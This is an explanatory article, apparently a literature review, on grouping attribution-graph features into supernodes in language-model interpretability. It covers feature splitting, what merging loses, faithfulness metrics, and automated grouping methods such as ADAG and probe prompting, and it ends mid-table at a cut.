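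They did the same with the Dallas prompt. When they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging almost any important part of a model can make the right answer less likely, but few interventions would produce the right capital of a different state.

### Why one concept takes many features

Researchers need to group features partly because one concept is often split into several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. Because of this, Ameisen and colleagues found that each candidate "during" feature was active on only some of their twelve prompts. The individual features may well have sensible meanings, such as different kinds of sentence in which "during" comes next.

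Larger dictionaries make feature splitting worse. As Ameisen and colleagues increased the size of their cross-layer transcoder, its features became less general. A smaller transcoder would reduce the splitting but capture less of the model's computation. Dictionaries with several levels of detail might avoid this trade-off, but the researchers worked around it by grouping features by hand.

Splitting can also cause a general feature to miss some of the cases it should cover. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for American cities that doesn't activate on New York or Los Angeles, because more specific features represent those two. This is called feature absorption. A researcher who notices that the general and specific features belong together can group them into a supernode, which covers the missing cases.

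It is often unclear whether the features being grouped are separate in the model itself. For words that rhyme with "bent", Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe features for several word endings, some of which match the rhyme only partly. They suggest that the model may combine these imprecise features, or that the transcoder may have split a single rhyme feature into several. They raise a similar doubt about addition. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of lookup features. The transcoder may have broken up a continuous structure, in which case the groups in the 36 + 59 diagram are parts of something simpler.

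### How much depends on judgement

Ameisen and colleagues left readers to judge their groups, and they call the grouping inherently somewhat subjective. They say that it also takes a lot of work, probably loses information and makes prompts hard to compare, because different features from the same category may be active on each prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also describe their published diagrams as subjective simplifications.

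The interventions only partly make up for this. The researchers usually changed a whole group at once and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. If one or two strong features produce that effect, the test can't show whether the other members belong in the group.

Researchers can also group features wrongly because they have mislabelled them. Working from text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a lookup feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. Grouping by that label would have merged two separate steps of the calculation. They found the mistake because they could check the feature against every possible addition problem. Researchers can't check features this way in ordinary language, and Ameisen and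 colleagues suspect that broad groups such as "harmful request" combine features with quite different roles.

Patel and colleagues offer some independent evidence that hand-made groups are coherent. They gave a language model a description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, one of them from that supernode. The model picked the right feature 66.6% of the time, compared with 22.1% for random groups and 10% by chance, so the hand-made groups have recognisable themes. Some of the model's errors may not reflect poor grouping, because annotators could also use a feature's position and edges to decide where it belonged. The score measures whether the features in a group share a topic, not whether they do the same job.

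Researchers can reduce the role of judgement by writing down the rule for which features belong in a supernode. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. They traced circuits in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and began by grouping and labelling features by hand. In the largest model, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article.

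They then replaced the manual search with a rule. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the logit of the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in five of its ten most activating texts. The rule found features similar to those they had picked by hand. Setting these features to zero made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activations by five corrected many of the models' mistakes. Boosting random features didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which the models tended to choose anyway.

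## What is lost when parts of a circuit are merged?

When researchers suppress a supernode and the output changes as their diagram predicts, they learn that the group matters as a whole, but not whether a single number can represent all its members. That depends on how strongly each member affects later parts of the network and how the members' activations vary across prompts.

### One number for several features

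Suppose the members of a group have activations *a*₁, *a*₂, … and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … to the same target feature. Each edge is an activation times a weight, so the merged edge is their sum:

merged edge = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

On the graph's own prompt, this sum is exactly the group's contribution to the target. Problems arise when someone describes the group by its total activity and a single weight. Readers tend to treat a box labelled "Texas" this way, assuming that its contribution to "Austin" grows in proportion to its activity.

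Suppose a group merges two features with weights 0.5 and 0.1. On the first prompt their activations are 2 and 1, so the merged edge is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. Dividing this by the total activity of 3 gives a group weight of about 0.37. On a second prompt the activations are 1 and 2. The total is still 3, so the group weight again predicts 1.1, which is 57% higher than the true value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

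Barring coincidences, a single group weight is exact on every prompt only if the members' weights are equal or their activations keep fixed proportions. Otherwise, the spread of the members' weights limits the error. The correct group weight for any prompt is an average of the members' weights, so here it must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If the weights ran only from 0.30 to 0.35, a group weight fitted on one prompt could overstate the correct weight for another by at most about 17%.

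In a real model, some weights also change between prompts, because they run through attention heads and depend on where the model attends. A group can also be a good summary for one target but not for another. The weights from the Texas features to "say Austin" may be similar, while only the feature for law and government has much effect on a feature for legislation.

Merging features whose weights have opposite signs causes a worse error. If two features have weights of +0.5 and −0.5 and both have an activation of 2, their edges are +1 and −1, so the merged edge is 0 and a diagram would show no connection. With activations of 3 and 1 the merged edge becomes +1, and with 1 and 3 it becomes −1, although the total activity is 4 in all three cases. Arora and colleagues designed their grouping software to keep features with opposing output effects separate.

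Merging the features on the receiving end can also lose information, because each has its own activation threshold. Suppose two features each need an input of at least 1.5 to become active. Their total input is 2 whether they receive 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, but one feature is active in the first case and neither is in the second.

The usual intervention, multiplying every member's activation by the same factor, can't detect unequal weights because it changes the merged edge by that factor whatever the individual weights are. In the first example, a factor of −1 changes the merged edge from 1.1 to −1.1. The group weight of 0.37 and a total activity of −3 also give −1.1, so the simplified description passes the test. To find differences in weight, a researcher has to change the members' activations relative to each other, either by altering one member at a time or by giving the group the activations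 it has on another prompt.

Most published tests of supernodes multiply every member by the same factor. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used −1. Patel and colleagues used 0 and 2 on groups that represent the intermediate state or country in questions about capitals. Setting a group to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. These results are good evidence that the groups contain something the model uses, but not that every member contributes.

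Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a harder test in which they suppressed the groups of features for one entity, amplified the matching groups for another, and checked whether the model's answer switched to the second. They compared each swap with one that used the same number of random features, spread over the same layers. These controls help show that the concept matters and not just the amount of interference. But the swaps scale all the amplified features by one multiplier, so they test the groups and not the individual members.

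### Influence, replacement and completeness

The scores that researchers most often report for a simplified graph measure how much of the computation it covers. They start from the matrix *A* of input shares used in pruning. The sum of its powers, which measures influence along all paths, has a shortcut:

*B* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the rule that *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + … equals 1/(1 − *x*) − 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1. The matrix sum is always finite because edges only run forwards through the network, so every path ends. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of *B*. If the graph includes several likely outputs, the software averages their rows, weighted by probability.

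To see how the scores work, suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half its input from a token in the prompt and half from a second error node. The token and the second error node then each have an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on the output, and the first error node has an influence of 0.2.

The replacement score is the tokens' share of the total influence from tokens and error nodes, which here is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.4. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. The output has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, so the score is (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67. This is higher than the replacement score because it counts the step from the feature to the output as explained,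 even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the number of steps in a path. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Per-layer transcoders generally produce longer paths. If about 80% of the influence survives each step, 64% survives two steps but only 41% survives four.

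The same scores can be applied to a pruned graph by treating everything removed as error. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues do this by adding each deleted node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues published the results at four pruning thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
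| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

On one prompt, removing the first nodes lowered completeness much less than removing later ones. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowered it by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowered it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. In general, the usual tenfold cut in nodes lowered completeness by only about 20%.

Researchers can score a grouped graph in the same way by counting ungrouped features as error. Birardi and Paulo report that, scored this way, the public hand-annotated graph for the Dallas prompt, with 21 features in five groups, has a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Their software reached 0.83 and 0.53, but it used far more features.

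But these figures would be the same if someone shuffled the 21 features among the five groups at random, or put them all into one. The formulas depend only on which features are grouped, not on which ones share a group. A high score therefore means that the groups contain the features that carry most of the influence, but it is no evidence that the members of a group are alike. The scores can't reveal cancellation either, because *A* contains absolute values. Two features with edges of +1 and −1 to the same target both count as influential, even though their effects on it cancel.

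A higher replacement score doesn't guarantee that the replacement model's outputs are closer to the original model's. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's more closely. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

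Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified supernode diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. A low score would therefore not mean that the interesting part was wrong. They left two tasks to future work, finding a principled way to reduce a graph to its interesting parts and measuring what kind of information is lost. One idea they mention is to study a family of similar prompts and ignore features that are active on all of them.

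This is a fair reason not to use the ordinary scores. But it means the numbers describe the pruned graph, while most readers see only the diagram drawn from it.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Merging adds its own errors to those already in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues measured the existing errors by intervening on the original model and comparing the results with what the graph implied.

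They first switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted the size of this change better than the strength of its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. For pairs of features, they then compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on the other with the actual effect of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

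A correlation of 0.72 is good support for using influence to decide what to prune, but weaker support for the arrows in a diagram. Influence has no sign, so the researchers ignored whether removing a feature made another feature more or less active. A graph could score well on this test and still be wrong about which features excite others and which suppress them.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same small change in it and in the original model, then comparing how the change spread. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got worse over the following layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate, and larger dictionaries made this worse. The researchers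 suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the local replacement model can't rescale its activations when they grow.

These results are hard to reconcile with the case studies, where suppressing a group often changed the output in the expected way many layers later. A likely explanation is that the case studies were a much weaker test, because they checked only the direction of effects. The graphs make far more detailed predictions, about the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature.

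Grouping could reduce some of these errors. If the errors for individual features were independent, they would partly cancel out when summed. But errors from frozen normalisation probably affect all the members of a group in similar ways, so they would remain. Ameisen and colleagues made these measurements on single features and on the replacement model, so the results don't show which effect is larger.

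### Merging that happens before the graph exists

A cross-layer transcoder already merges steps when it learns a feature that writes to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", this cut the average path length between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read. Tracing them is also less likely to fail, because one missing feature in a long chain of near-copies stops a researcher from following the path any further back.

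In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. The shorter, cross-layer graph does not show this loop, so grouping its features later cannot recover it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model really works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

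Such a case is difficult to settle in a language model because nobody knows the correct circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* therefore uses a small network built by hand. The network takes four inputs, *a* to *d*, each +1 or −1, and determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences. One of them, for example, computes *a* − *b* − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

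A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph made from this transcoder would show two separate one-step paths, from the inputs to the differences and from the inputs to the answer. A reader of the graph would expect the answer to stay correct if the link between the two layers were cut, but cutting it breaks the answer, which in the real network depends on the differences.

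Training favours this kind of shortcut. It penalises the transcoder for every active feature, but an active feature can write to additional layers for little extra penalty. The common version of the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's output vectors. Concatenating two output vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length about 1.4, whereas two separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 2.

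Language models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in per-layer graphs built up steadily with depth. The researchers call this indirect evidence because it doesn't show that any particular step is missing. One reader objected that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1.

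A transcoder for a single layer can also merge things that the model keeps apart. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. The transcoders normally learned the right solution, with one feature for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one example, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder learned a special feature for that example.

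This feature reduces the penalty because one feature is active instead of three. But it represents three independent calculations as one. On the repeated example, it makes the first output depend partly on the second and third inputs, which have no effect on it in the real layer. Intervening on the second input would therefore change the first output in the transcoder but not in the model.

Olah tried adding a penalty for any mismatch between the two systems' Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the special feature almost completely. He presents the results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. When a model spreads one concept over ten neurons, some of the small sensitivities in its Jacobian are side effects of sharing those neurons rather than steps worth describing.

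### Faithfulness scores depend on how parts are removed

Fidelity scores for whole circuits, such as the 87% for the IOI circuit, depend heavily on how the test is run, even though they come from running the model itself. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that with other reasonable ways of running the IOI test, the score rose above 100% or fell below zero.

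Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, computed separately at each token position. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads, the score rose substantially. Scores were lower when they used activations from a single other prompt instead of an average over many, or when they ignored token positions. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the parts left out must matter.

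Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the full model's average logit difference. If a researcher calculates the percentage for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

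Scores for individual prompts also varied widely. The middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Merged descriptions can have the same problem. In the example with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, a group weight of 0.3 would be right on average over prompts with opposite proportions but wrong on each of them.

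Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit explains depends partly on how components are removed. Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it carries, while replacing the output with an average over similar prompts removes only what differs between those prompts. If outputs are set to zero, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas if they are averaged, it only has to explain which name the model produces.

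Miller and colleagues confirmed the point on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a written program. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of the network's connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues adjusted the methods to work on connections and compared the results with the circuit needed when values are swapped, all three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

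More recent work has found that the choice of unit can matter even more. A test that keeps every outgoing connection of a chosen head treats the head and its connections as one unit, which is itself a form of merging. This choice greatly raised apparent accuracy in the study of copying in Pythia models. For the IOI circuit, however, the score was higher when Miller and colleagues tested individual connections. One possible reason for the difference is that a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, while accuracy can't exceed 100%. No standard correction makes scores for coarse and fine units comparable.

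The copying study also gives a reason to think that some lost details don't matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models, using sequences made of rarer or more common words. The circuits had visibly different connections, and the circuits from rarer words were larger. Yet connections found with one set of words generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Much of the detail that distinguished the circuits was an accident of the search, so a coarser description could omit it and lose little information about the model.

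To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. In these models, the circuits differed in both their connections and what they could do.

### Few direct measurements of the loss

A direct test of merging would predict the effects of interventions on one set of features twice, first with the features kept separate and then with each group reduced to a single number, and compare both sets of predictions with the original model. Very few such measurements seem to have been published, and none of the supernode studies described so far includes one. Those studies report how much influence the grouped features carry, how recognisable their common theme is, or whether scaling the whole group changes the output. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed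 a more systematic way of forming and checking supernodes among the field's open questions. Research on high-level variables comes closer to a direct test, because it measures how often a proposed variable predicts the model's output after a swap.

Scoring groups on whether their themes are recognisable is a particularly poor substitute for measuring what merging loses. When Patel and colleagues let their software group more of each graph, the average group grew from about 4 features to 26, and the share of features that a language model could match to the right group rose from 81% to 93%. The score rose even though larger groups usually discard more detail.

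The loss is easiest to see in arithmetic, where researchers already know much of the structure. Patel and colleagues found that their software's labels for addition prompts were too coarse to capture this structure. In a sum such as 36 + 59, features for the last digit and features for the approximate size belong to separate paths. A group labelled "numbers" could contain both and have a clear theme, but the diagram would no longer show how the model gets 95.

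## Can software do the grouping?

Three recent pipelines group the nodes of an attribution graph with little human help. Arora and colleagues published ADAG in April 2026, Birardi and Paulo revised a method called probe prompting in June, and in August Patel and colleagues described a third method, in which a language model does the grouping. The methods differ mainly in what they use as evidence that two nodes are alike.

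### Clustering neurons by their causes and effects

ADAG can work on any attribution graph, but its designers mostly used it on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Arora and colleagues had grouped such neurons by hand in their earlier study of neuron circuits. Tracing the Dallas question gave them 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction. But they had left out more than 90% of the neurons, and concluded that the field needed a principled way to cluster neurons.

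ADAG first computes two profiles for each neuron on each prompt. The input profile lists how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The output profile lists how much the neuron raises or lowers the logits of the five most likely next tokens. People who group nodes by hand usually look at the text near where a node is active, but Arora and colleagues found that this context is often too narrow. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

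The software then compares every pair of neurons. It measures how closely their input profiles match (*a*) and how closely their output profiles match (*c*), using cosine similarity and replacing negative values with zero. It combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × *a* × *c* ÷ (*a* + *c*)

A harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. With *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, it is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the outputs in opposite directions, *c* becomes zero and so does their similarity. ADAG tries to separate neurons that promote "Austin" from neurons that suppress it in this way. It averages the result over all the prompts on which both neurons appear. Two neurons that never appear on the same prompt get a similarity of zero, even if they play the same role, one for Texas and the other for California.

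The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links of varying strength and searches for groups with strong links inside and weak links to everything else. The researchers choose the number of groups, and they used 64 for a set of 50 questions about state capitals.

Finally, language models describe the groups. One model writes several candidate descriptions of a group's average profile. Another model predicts the profile from only a description and the prompts. The software scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and keeps the best. A third model shortens the results to a label of a few words.

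### Sorting features by their responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo used features from a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2 2B. In their method, a language model writes four or five probe prompts that resemble the original in structure but vary its content. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software records how active each feature is at every token of every probe, then summarises each feature's activity in a short list of numbers called its activation signature.

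The probes help because a single prompt can be misleading. One feature in layer 20 is active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could be a detector for "is". In the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and in each case "capital" comes soon afterwards. The software therefore treats it as a "say capital" feature.

A fixed set of rules assigns each feature to one of four roles. The software tries the rules in the order shown and uses the first that fits.

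| Role | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Its peak is on the same single word in at least 80% of probes | Active on "iPhone" and almost nothing else |
| Say-X | Its peak is on function words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Active on "is" where a founder's name should follow |
| Relationship | It is active across much of each probe, with no clear peak | Active throughout sentences about capitals and states |
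| Concept | It mostly peaks on content words, but not always the same one | Active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting" |

The software also names each feature. It names dictionary and concept features after the word on which they are most active. For say-X features, it uses the nearest suitable content word within seven tokens. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

A researcher can trace every assignment back to a rule, which is harder with the other two methods. The thresholds came from trial and error on a few pilot graphs, but moving any of the four main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The number of roles is more arbitrary. When Birardi and Paulo ran standard clustering methods on the signatures, the methods favoured between 8 and 13 clusters, so the four roles merge some distinct types of feature.

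### Asking a language model to group descriptions

Patel and colleagues set out to find the simplest method that would work. GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature, based on five passages that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
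2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group or leaving it out. It can create new groups, but the instructions say this should be rare.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant.

In all three phases, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely outputs. Its instructions are to drop any group with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning. This makes the graph easier to read but favours groups that fit the expected reasoning. GPT-5 mini can connect Dallas to Texas, so it may keep a "Texas" group and discard a puzzling one that might have revealed something new. The instructions also require names to come from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

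The method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. A thousand of the smaller graphs would cost about $50, whereas annotating them by hand would take one person most of a year.

Patel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. They had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each annotated graph was, reviewed ten of them and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma's next word was "Fork". The graph contained several groups about rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river, but the researchers did not test this by intervening on those groups.

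### What each method overlooks

| Method | Evidence that two nodes are alike | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | The same prompt tokens drive them, and they have the same effects on likely outputs | Edges between nodes, and behaviour on text outside the chosen dataset |
| Probe prompting | They have the same role and the same name, based on where they are active | Edges between nodes, and effects on the output |
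| Language model | Their written descriptions are similar | Edges between nodes, and each node's layer and token position |

None of the methods uses the edges between nodes to form groups, although people who group by hand often do. Ignoring the edges can hide the order of the reasoning steps. In the hand-made groups for Llama's Dallas circuit, "Dallas" and "Texas" are separate because going from the city to the state is the first step. ADAG instead produced a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", probably because both kinds of neuron get their input from the token "Dallas" and favour the same outputs. Their profiles would then look alike even if one kind feeds the other.

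Probe prompting has a different weakness. A "say Austin" label means only that the feature was active near a place where "Austin" came next, not that anyone measured the feature's effect on "Austin". The late feature in Claude's Dallas graph that makes "Austin" less likely could easily end up in a "say Austin" group. ADAG separates features like this by their output profiles. Patel and colleagues instead tell the language model to put them in a "suppress" group, which works only if the description mentions the suppression.

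Probe prompting also relies on a list of 87 English function words. Birardi and Paulo got incoherent results on a French prompt until they added French words to the list.

### Are the groups coherent?

Arora and colleagues compared their clustering with several alternatives on the state capitals questions, including k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres.

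| Method | Clusters | Imbalance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 16 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| ADAG | 64 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| K-means | 16 | 2.97 | −0.06 | 14.4% |
| K-means | 64 | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Imbalance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. With 64 clusters, imbalance would be 4.16 if one cluster held just over half the neurons and the other 63 shared the rest equally. A diagram with one box that large would not be very useful. Opposing pairs are neurons in the same cluster whose effects on every recorded output have opposite signs.

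The silhouette measures how separate the clusters are. For each neuron, let *p* be its average distance from the other members of its own cluster and *q* its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. The neuron's silhouette is *q* − *p*, divided by the larger of the two. Neurons in well-separated clusters score close to 1, and a negative score means a neuron is closer to another cluster than to its own.

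ADAG's best score of 0.19 is therefore low. If a typical neuron is at a distance of 1 from the nearest other cluster, it is still about 0.81 from its own. Since 0.19 is an average, some neurons are probably closer to a neighbouring cluster than to their own. The clusters look more like regions of a continuous space than separate objects, and somebody else could reasonably have drawn the borders elsewhere.

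A variant of the method reached a silhouette of 0.27 with 64 clusters, but its clusters were much less equal in size and 5.2% of the pairs within them were opposed. Arora and colleagues preferred the more balanced version, which makes sense for a diagram that people have to read. Their choice therefore depended on readers' convenience as well as the structure of the data.

The comparison with k-means is biased towards ADAG. The silhouette score uses the same kind of profile similarity that ADAG clusters by, and the harmonic mean is designed to avoid opposing pairs. The table is good evidence that the algorithm does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence that the clusters match real divisions within the model.

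ADAG's descriptions compare fairly well with human ones. An expert, given the same information as the language model, described eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit (the original six and two more about locations). For inputs, the expert's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.78 with the actual profiles, and the model's had 0.77. For outputs, the expert's had 0.65 and the model's 0.81. But the model's figures are for the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same score, which gives it an advantage.

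The short labels are less reliable. Arora and colleagues published two sets of labels for the same 64 clusters, some of which differ a lot. A cluster that suppresses certain answers is labeled "not factual city answers" in one table and "not Phoenix Arizona" in the other. Another is labeled "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Someone who read only the labels might think they described four different clusters.

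Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with hand-made ones. They used only the 50 most influential features in each graph to make the group sizes similar. A language model acting as judge matched feature descriptions to the right group 80.8% of the time for the automatic groups and 66.6% of the time for the hand-made ones.

However, this test favours the software, which formed its groups from the same descriptions. A second test used passages of text instead. The judge saw ten passages and had to choose the five that activated features in the group. The automatic groups scored 81.7%, the hand-made groups 81.8% and random groups 54.7%. The second test seems fairer, and it suggests that the automatic and hand-made groups are about equally coherent.

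### What happens when researchers remove a group?

Before any intervention, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues removed one ADAG cluster at a time by setting its neurons to zero. Removing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. The model apparently still identified the state but not its capital. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing "not southern capitals", a cluster that normally makes the answer less likely, raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

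These effects fit the labels, and nobody had to sort neurons by hand to find them. But only three of the 25 clusters in the Dallas results moved the probability of "Austin" by more than three percentage points. Many of the others have labels about other places, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" or "Hawaii Hilo". These clusters are in the graph because ADAG clusters neurons over all 50 questions together, and a few of their neurons are slightly active on the Dallas question.

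The results for other states are less consistent. On a question whose answer is Sacramento, removing "capital city first token" made the model answer "California", much like the Texas result. But removing "Los Angeles California", the apparent counterpart of "Dallas Texas", left "Sacramento" at 89%, only a few points below its level after most other removals. The model may represent California in several places, or ADAG may have put some of the important neurons in other clusters.

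On the question about Georgia, the model's top answer was the state's name instead of "Atlanta" after every removal except one. When the researchers removed a cluster labelled "state name bias", "Atlanta" became the top answer with 44%. This result is useful because the label predicts the kind of mistake the cluster contributes to.

Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Removing the cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, and removing the one labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%. Most other removals left it above 99%. The researchers describe the second cluster as a broad one for capitals in general, though a reader would expect from its label that removing it would have no effect on "Austin".

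In a more practical application, Arora and colleagues used ADAG to find clusters that affect how often Llama gives harmful medical advice.

Patel and colleagues tested their method on 100 questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. It found a group for the intermediate step for 97 of them. The researchers checked the other three by hand. In two, the right features were in the graph but the software had failed to group them. In the third, heavy pruning had left no such features. Scaling the groups had the expected effects even on questions the model got wrong.

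Finding 97 of 100 intermediate steps is impressive for such a simple method, but the task was easier because the researchers knew which state or country to look for. The count covers only that one group in each graph, so it doesn't measure whether the other groups were correct or whether the software missed steps nobody expected.

The method also seems to depend on nodes that are easy to describe. When Patel and colleagues ran it on neurons instead of transcoder features, it grouped only 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the features. On a question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons. ADAG has less of this problem because it forms clusters before anyone describes them.

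### Can the groups swap one answer for another?

Birardi and Paulo ran the largest test of automatic groups. They suppressed one entity's groups, amplified another's, and counted the swap as a success if the second entity's answer appeared in the model's next few words. The outcome was less predetermined than in Ameisen and colleagues' case studies, because Birardi and Paulo let the attention patterns change in response to the swap instead of holding them fixed.

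They used four kinds of question, which asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company that makes a given product, and the first name of the artist who made a given painting. Each kind has three fields that a researcher can intervene on. In the questions about capitals, these are the city, the state and the capital.

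There were two controls. The random control used features from outside the relevant groups, matched by number and layer. The influence-matched control added features with the highest influence scores until their total influence matched that of the groups. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps.

| Questions | Pairs | All fields, default strength | Best fixed choice of fields | Best fields and strength for each pair | Random control | Influence-matched control |
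|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2,450 | 31.4 | 43.6 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
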